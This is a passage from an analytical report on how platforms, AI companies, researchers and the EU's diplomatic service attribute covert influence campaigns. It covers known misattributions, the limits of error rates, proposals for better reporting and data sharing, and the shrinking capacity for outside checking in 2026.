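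Identifying the firm behind a network may not reveal much, as two older cases show. In August 2022 Meta linked a network to Mind Force, an Israeli public relations firm. The accounts posted about Palestinian, Angolan and Nigerian politics, and the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied part of the network, found no evidence of separate operations for the three subjects. As with STOIC, a single team had apparently worked on unrelated topics. In December 2021 Twitter for the first time attributed a Chinese network to a private company, Changyu Culture, which Stanford described as acting on behalf of the government. If Twitter's own data showed the government's role, this would be another exception, but Stanford's summary doesn't explain how anyone established that role.

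The companies may also know more about clients than they publish. The four campaigns with outside evidence all touched on wars, elections or territorial disputes, which attract reporters and prosecutors. Nobody has put similar effort into finding out who paid for LKM's articles, if anyone did.

The cases also differ in how long evidence about the client took to become public. The newspapers named STOIC's alleged client a week after the firm was named, whereas the public evidence about Doppelganger's client came almost 21 months after Meta named the two companies. More may be known about the clients in some of the 2026 cases in two years, although Fazze's client is still unknown after more than five.

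### Four types of error, and how they came to light

Twitter's Venezuelan accounts are the clearest example of attribution to the wrong country. Twitter found the mistake itself, less than four months after publishing its archive. But FiveThirtyEight had already published tweets from the Russian list in July 2018, so the wrong label had misled people for at least six months.

Romania came close to blaming the wrong client. The interior ministry didn't say Russia had paid for the influencers, but it called their campaign identical to a Russian one. Snoop reported the National Liberal Party's role about two weeks after the president released the ministry's note. The court had annulled the election by then, though on wider grounds than this one campaign.

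Platforms looking for influence accounts have acted against real users several times. In October 2017 Twitter suspended an American named Robert Delaware and sent Congress a record of his account as evidence of Russian interference. The House Intelligence Committee then published a list of 2,754 accounts that included his. Vice's *Twitter Re-Activated an Account* reports that Twitter restored the account after Motherboard, Vice's technology site, wrote about the mistake. Twitter would not say whether it had misidentified anyone else or would ask Congress to amend the list. Delaware was back on Twitter within weeks, but his name stayed in the congressional record. Reddit also banned several users in 2018 while looking for Russian trolls. Global Voices' *In the fight against pro-Kremlin bots, tech companies are suspending regular users* (2018) reports that not all of them had provable links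 to the Kremlin.

Outside researchers have made similar mistakes, or at least invited them. In 2017 and 2018, the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a research group, ran a dashboard called Hamilton 68 that summarised what a private list of Twitter accounts was promoting. Critics later reported, citing internal Twitter documents, that the list included ordinary Americans. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Fact Sheet* replies that genuine Americans were included because they belonged to networks that spread or engaged with Russian propaganda, and that analysts had not labelled them as bots or Russians. But Racket News' *Hamilton 68* quotes the dashboard's original page, which had a section titled "Content Tweeted by Bots and Trolls", and most readers would have taken that title literally.

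The Clemson University researchers, who did much of the useful checking in the cases above, have also faced this criticism. *New Twitter Files 21 Shows Witch Hunt for Russian Bots*, published by the conservative site NewsBusters, repeats a claim that both Clemson and Twitter listed Americans as Russian trolls. Clemson's database started from accounts that Twitter had acknowledged, so it would have included some of Twitter's mistakes.

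The most common problem is that other people overstate a careful finding. For example, OpenAI thought an unnamed private company was likely behind Data Center Bandwagon. The headline of Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026), *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, attributed the campaign to China, though the article's opening sentence kept the word "likely". Anyone can catch such a mistake in minutes by reading the original, but the company that published it has little reason to object when others overstate its findings.

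News that a campaign has been exposed can also reach more people than the campaign did. Stan (2026), in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience*, reports that X's announcement about the accounts had 3.2 million views, while the accounts' posts had almost no audience.

Another possible mistake doesn't fit any of these types. In December 2021 Twitter announced that it had suspended a single network of spam accounts supporting Venezuela's government, and said their owners might have been paid to post. The Stanford Internet Observatory studied the accounts and thought they might be better described as four or five groups, linked only by shared hashtags, mentions of the same public figures and similar rule-breaking. It could not verify that anyone had paid them. Twitter may therefore have been wrong that the accounts belonged together, which is the most basic claim in attribution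 and usually the safest.

### Why these errors give no error rate

All the known errors were found by people who had both a reason to check the attribution and the evidence to do so. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic could check most of those companies' attributions, so the lack of known errors is little evidence of how often they are right.

Suppose, with invented figures, that two companies each publish 50 attributions. The first gets 5 wrong but shares its data, and outsiders find 3 of the errors. The second gets 10 wrong and shares nothing, and outsiders find 1. The public would see an error rate of 6% for the first company and 2% for the second, even though the second made twice as many errors. Twitter withdrew about 6% of the accounts in its Russian archive, but that figure is also misleading as an error rate because it covers one set of accounts and only the mistakes Twitter noticed.

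The published cases are not a random sample. *Politics and Propaganda on Social Media* (Mugurtay, Duygu and Varol, 2024) counts takedowns of state-linked networks from 2018 to 2022, which involved 22 countries on Twitter and 48 on Meta. Both companies acted more often against networks from less democratic countries. The takedown data alone can't show whether those governments run more covert campaigns or the companies look harder there.

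### Better reporting and what it would cost

The easiest improvement would be to give each claim its own confidence level, as Anthropic already does in some surveillance cases. The main drawback is that a firm or government could quote a "low confidence" grade as if it covered the whole report. Companies would also get weaker headlines, and a few would probably have to admit that they were guessing about the client.

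Published indicators let outsiders test a finding and extend it. In November 2023 Meta named 90 accounts on X connected to networks from China, Russia and Iran. Stanford's *How Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior continues on Social Platforms* (2024) describes how researchers used these to find 21 more that seemed to belong to the Chinese operation. Operators learn something from such lists, but they already know which of their accounts a platform has removed. The greater harm is to bystanders. Delaware's name was on a published list, and the Chinese accounts had apparently taken their profile pictures from real Americans' LinkedIn pages, so a careless screenshot would expose those people a second time.

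Sharing the underlying data lets researchers check attributions much more deeply, as Stanford did with the Venezuelan spam accounts. Roth defended the practice in 2019, saying "Definitive attribution is very, very difficult", as quoted in The Moscow Times' *Twitter Says Troll Accounts Linked to Russia Were Actually Venezuelan, Revises Data* (2019). Privacy is the main objection. Twitter would not publish data on people without ties to a state, which protected ordinary users but also left out contractors whose client was unknown, the cases where attribution most needs checking. A better rule would give vetted researchers private access to data on such cases. AI providers would need stricter limits than Twitter did, since prompts can contain other people's letters, medical details or passwords.

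Sharing also takes time. Stanford received one of the networks in Twitter's December 2021 announcement almost twelve weeks in advance, and part of the Mind Force network seven weeks before Meta announced it.

A right of reply would help most when the company names a small firm. BBS had to answer Anthropic after publication, when newspapers were already repeating the allegation. Advance warning could give a firm time to delete material, and STOIC removed promotional posts within days of its exposure. But a company could save its records, ban the accounts and then give the firm two days to respond before publishing. It would still risk a lawsuit, and a denial that it can't rebut without revealing its methods.

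Public corrections are easy to write, but they are embarrassing and critics will use them. Even so, Twitter's 2019 correction and OpenAI's lower rating for Stop News were much more useful than Twitter's silence about Delaware. A correction should list the accounts that changed and the earlier claims that depended on them.

Companies would also need to screen requests for corrections, since operators abuse complaint systems. In Tanzania, supporters of the ruling party copied activists' tweets onto websites, backdated the copies and reported the activists for copyright infringement, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory. Twitter suspended at least two of the activists' accounts and later restored them. To contest a complaint, an activist had to hand over personal information, which is dangerous for anyone who relies on anonymity.

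With better sharing between companies, one platform's discovery would lead to action on others. Eleven weeks after Meta named 90 accounts, X had removed only 4 of them. It suspended 81 more about twelve days after the Washington Post wrote about the delay. A week after another Meta report, the Alliance for Securing Democracy found that 11 platforms had removed none of the accounts Meta had named on their services, while X had removed 10% and Reddit 95%.

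A low figure doesn't necessarily mean a platform was negligent, because it may have investigated and disagreed, as Stanford acknowledges. A platform that simply deletes whatever another company lists would have a high figure, but it would also copy that company's mistakes.

### The EU diplomatic service's categories

The European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, has done more than most institutions to standardise attribution. It uses the term "foreign information manipulation and interference" for intentional and coordinated manipulation by states, other actors and their proxies. Analysts group accounts, websites and methods that seem to have a single source into an "information manipulation set". The definition distinguishes the set from the actor behind it, who may be unknown. Many threat reports blur this distinction between showing that accounts belong together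 and identifying who is responsible for them.

For the connections between channels and states, the service has a model called the FIMI Exposure Matrix, described in EEAS's *Inside the infrastructure of Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference (FIMI) operations*. The service's latest annual report, EEAS (2026), sorts the 3,000 most active channels into four categories:

| Category | Share of channels |
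|---|---|
| Official state channels | 2.5% |
| State-controlled outlets | 7% |
| State-linked channels | 4.5% |
| State-aligned channels | 86% |

A contractor's accounts would usually fall into the last category, which is the weakest claim. "Aligned" means that a channel fits with a state's activity, but the EEAS has not attributed it to that state. A firm that rents the same fake accounts to a Russian operation and to a casino could look aligned with Russia.

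The EEAS recorded 540 incidents in 2025 and attributed 29% to Russia and 6% to China. It left 65% unattributed, though it noted signs of coordination with channels tied to Russia or China, and it says outsourcing makes attribution harder. In the foreword, Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, writes that "we know who our enemies are", a much more confident claim than those figures support.

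The EEAS also acknowledges that uneven access to data affects its findings. It found 88% of the recorded activity on X, which it attributes partly to X's data being easier to get than other platforms'.

The report also proposes a "deterrence playbook" that would use sanctions, law enforcement and platform regulation against the intermediaries and service providers that operations depend on. This helps in contractor cases because punishing a firm requires evidence about the firm, not its client. The EU sanctioned Social Design Agency more than a year before the public could read the notes of its Kremlin meetings. But wrongly naming a company would do much more harm under this policy than in a threat report, because the company would lose its bank accounts and not just customers.

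### Who can still check in 2026

Fewer people can check platforms' claims now than in 2021. Twitter gave researchers its last six datasets on 26 October 2022, and Elon Musk bought the company the next day. A couple of months later he laid off the team that investigated misinformation campaigns, according to Mugurtay and colleagues. The Stanford Internet Observatory, which published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations between 2019 and 2024, has also closed. DiResta, who worked there, blames political pressure from people who deny the result of the 2020 election.

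DiResta argues that X's August 2026 announcement about Chinese accounts did badly what Twitter and Stanford used to do well. She also points out that it came nearly three months after OpenAI had described what looks like some of the same network. She concludes that platforms still remove accounts but no longer allow the scrutiny that used to accompany removals.

Sarah Rogers, the US under secretary of state for public diplomacy, welcomed the same announcement as "a shift toward counterspeech and exposure". She believes the earlier system involved censorship, and has accused the Global Engagement Center, a now-closed State Department office that countered foreign propaganda, of "censorship-by-proxy" during the 2020 election through a research partnership that Stanford started. DiResta, who helped run the partnership, replies that the center sent it 15 tips, 13 of which mentioned foreign state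 media, and that none asked for anyone to be censored. The researchers thought nine of the tips were worth raising with a platform.

Rogers and DiResta both say they favour exposure, and on that point DiResta has the better argument, because X exposed very little. Rogers's side reasonably objects that a company labelled people like Delaware as part of a foreign operation without public evidence. But secrecy made such mistakes harder to find. Outsiders could not test Hamilton 68's list while it was private, and they can't test X's list now.

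Some checking continues, such as Darren Linvill's search for the data centre posts, although Stan notes that The Next Web had not reviewed Linvill's spreadsheet of the results. Linvill and his Clemson colleague Patrick Warren also described a method that needs less data to Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*. They studied 11 invented stories about Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky from the Russian operation Storm-1516. Commercial monitoring tools often show only how many posts contain certain words, so Linvill and Warren measured the share of posts about Zelensky that also contained a word from the story, such as "yacht" or "Cartier". Before a story appeared, the share was close to zero. In the following week, on average, about 8% of posts about him on X concerned the story.

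Counting posts that mention Zelensky and Cartier together works as a measure of reach because hardly anyone had mentioned the two together before. The researchers also read a large sample of full posts to check that the counts meant what they seemed to. The method would not work for High Five's comments praising President Marcos, which used the same words as his real supporters. It also cannot show who started a story, so Warren and Linvill relied on earlier work that had tied these stories to Storm-1516.
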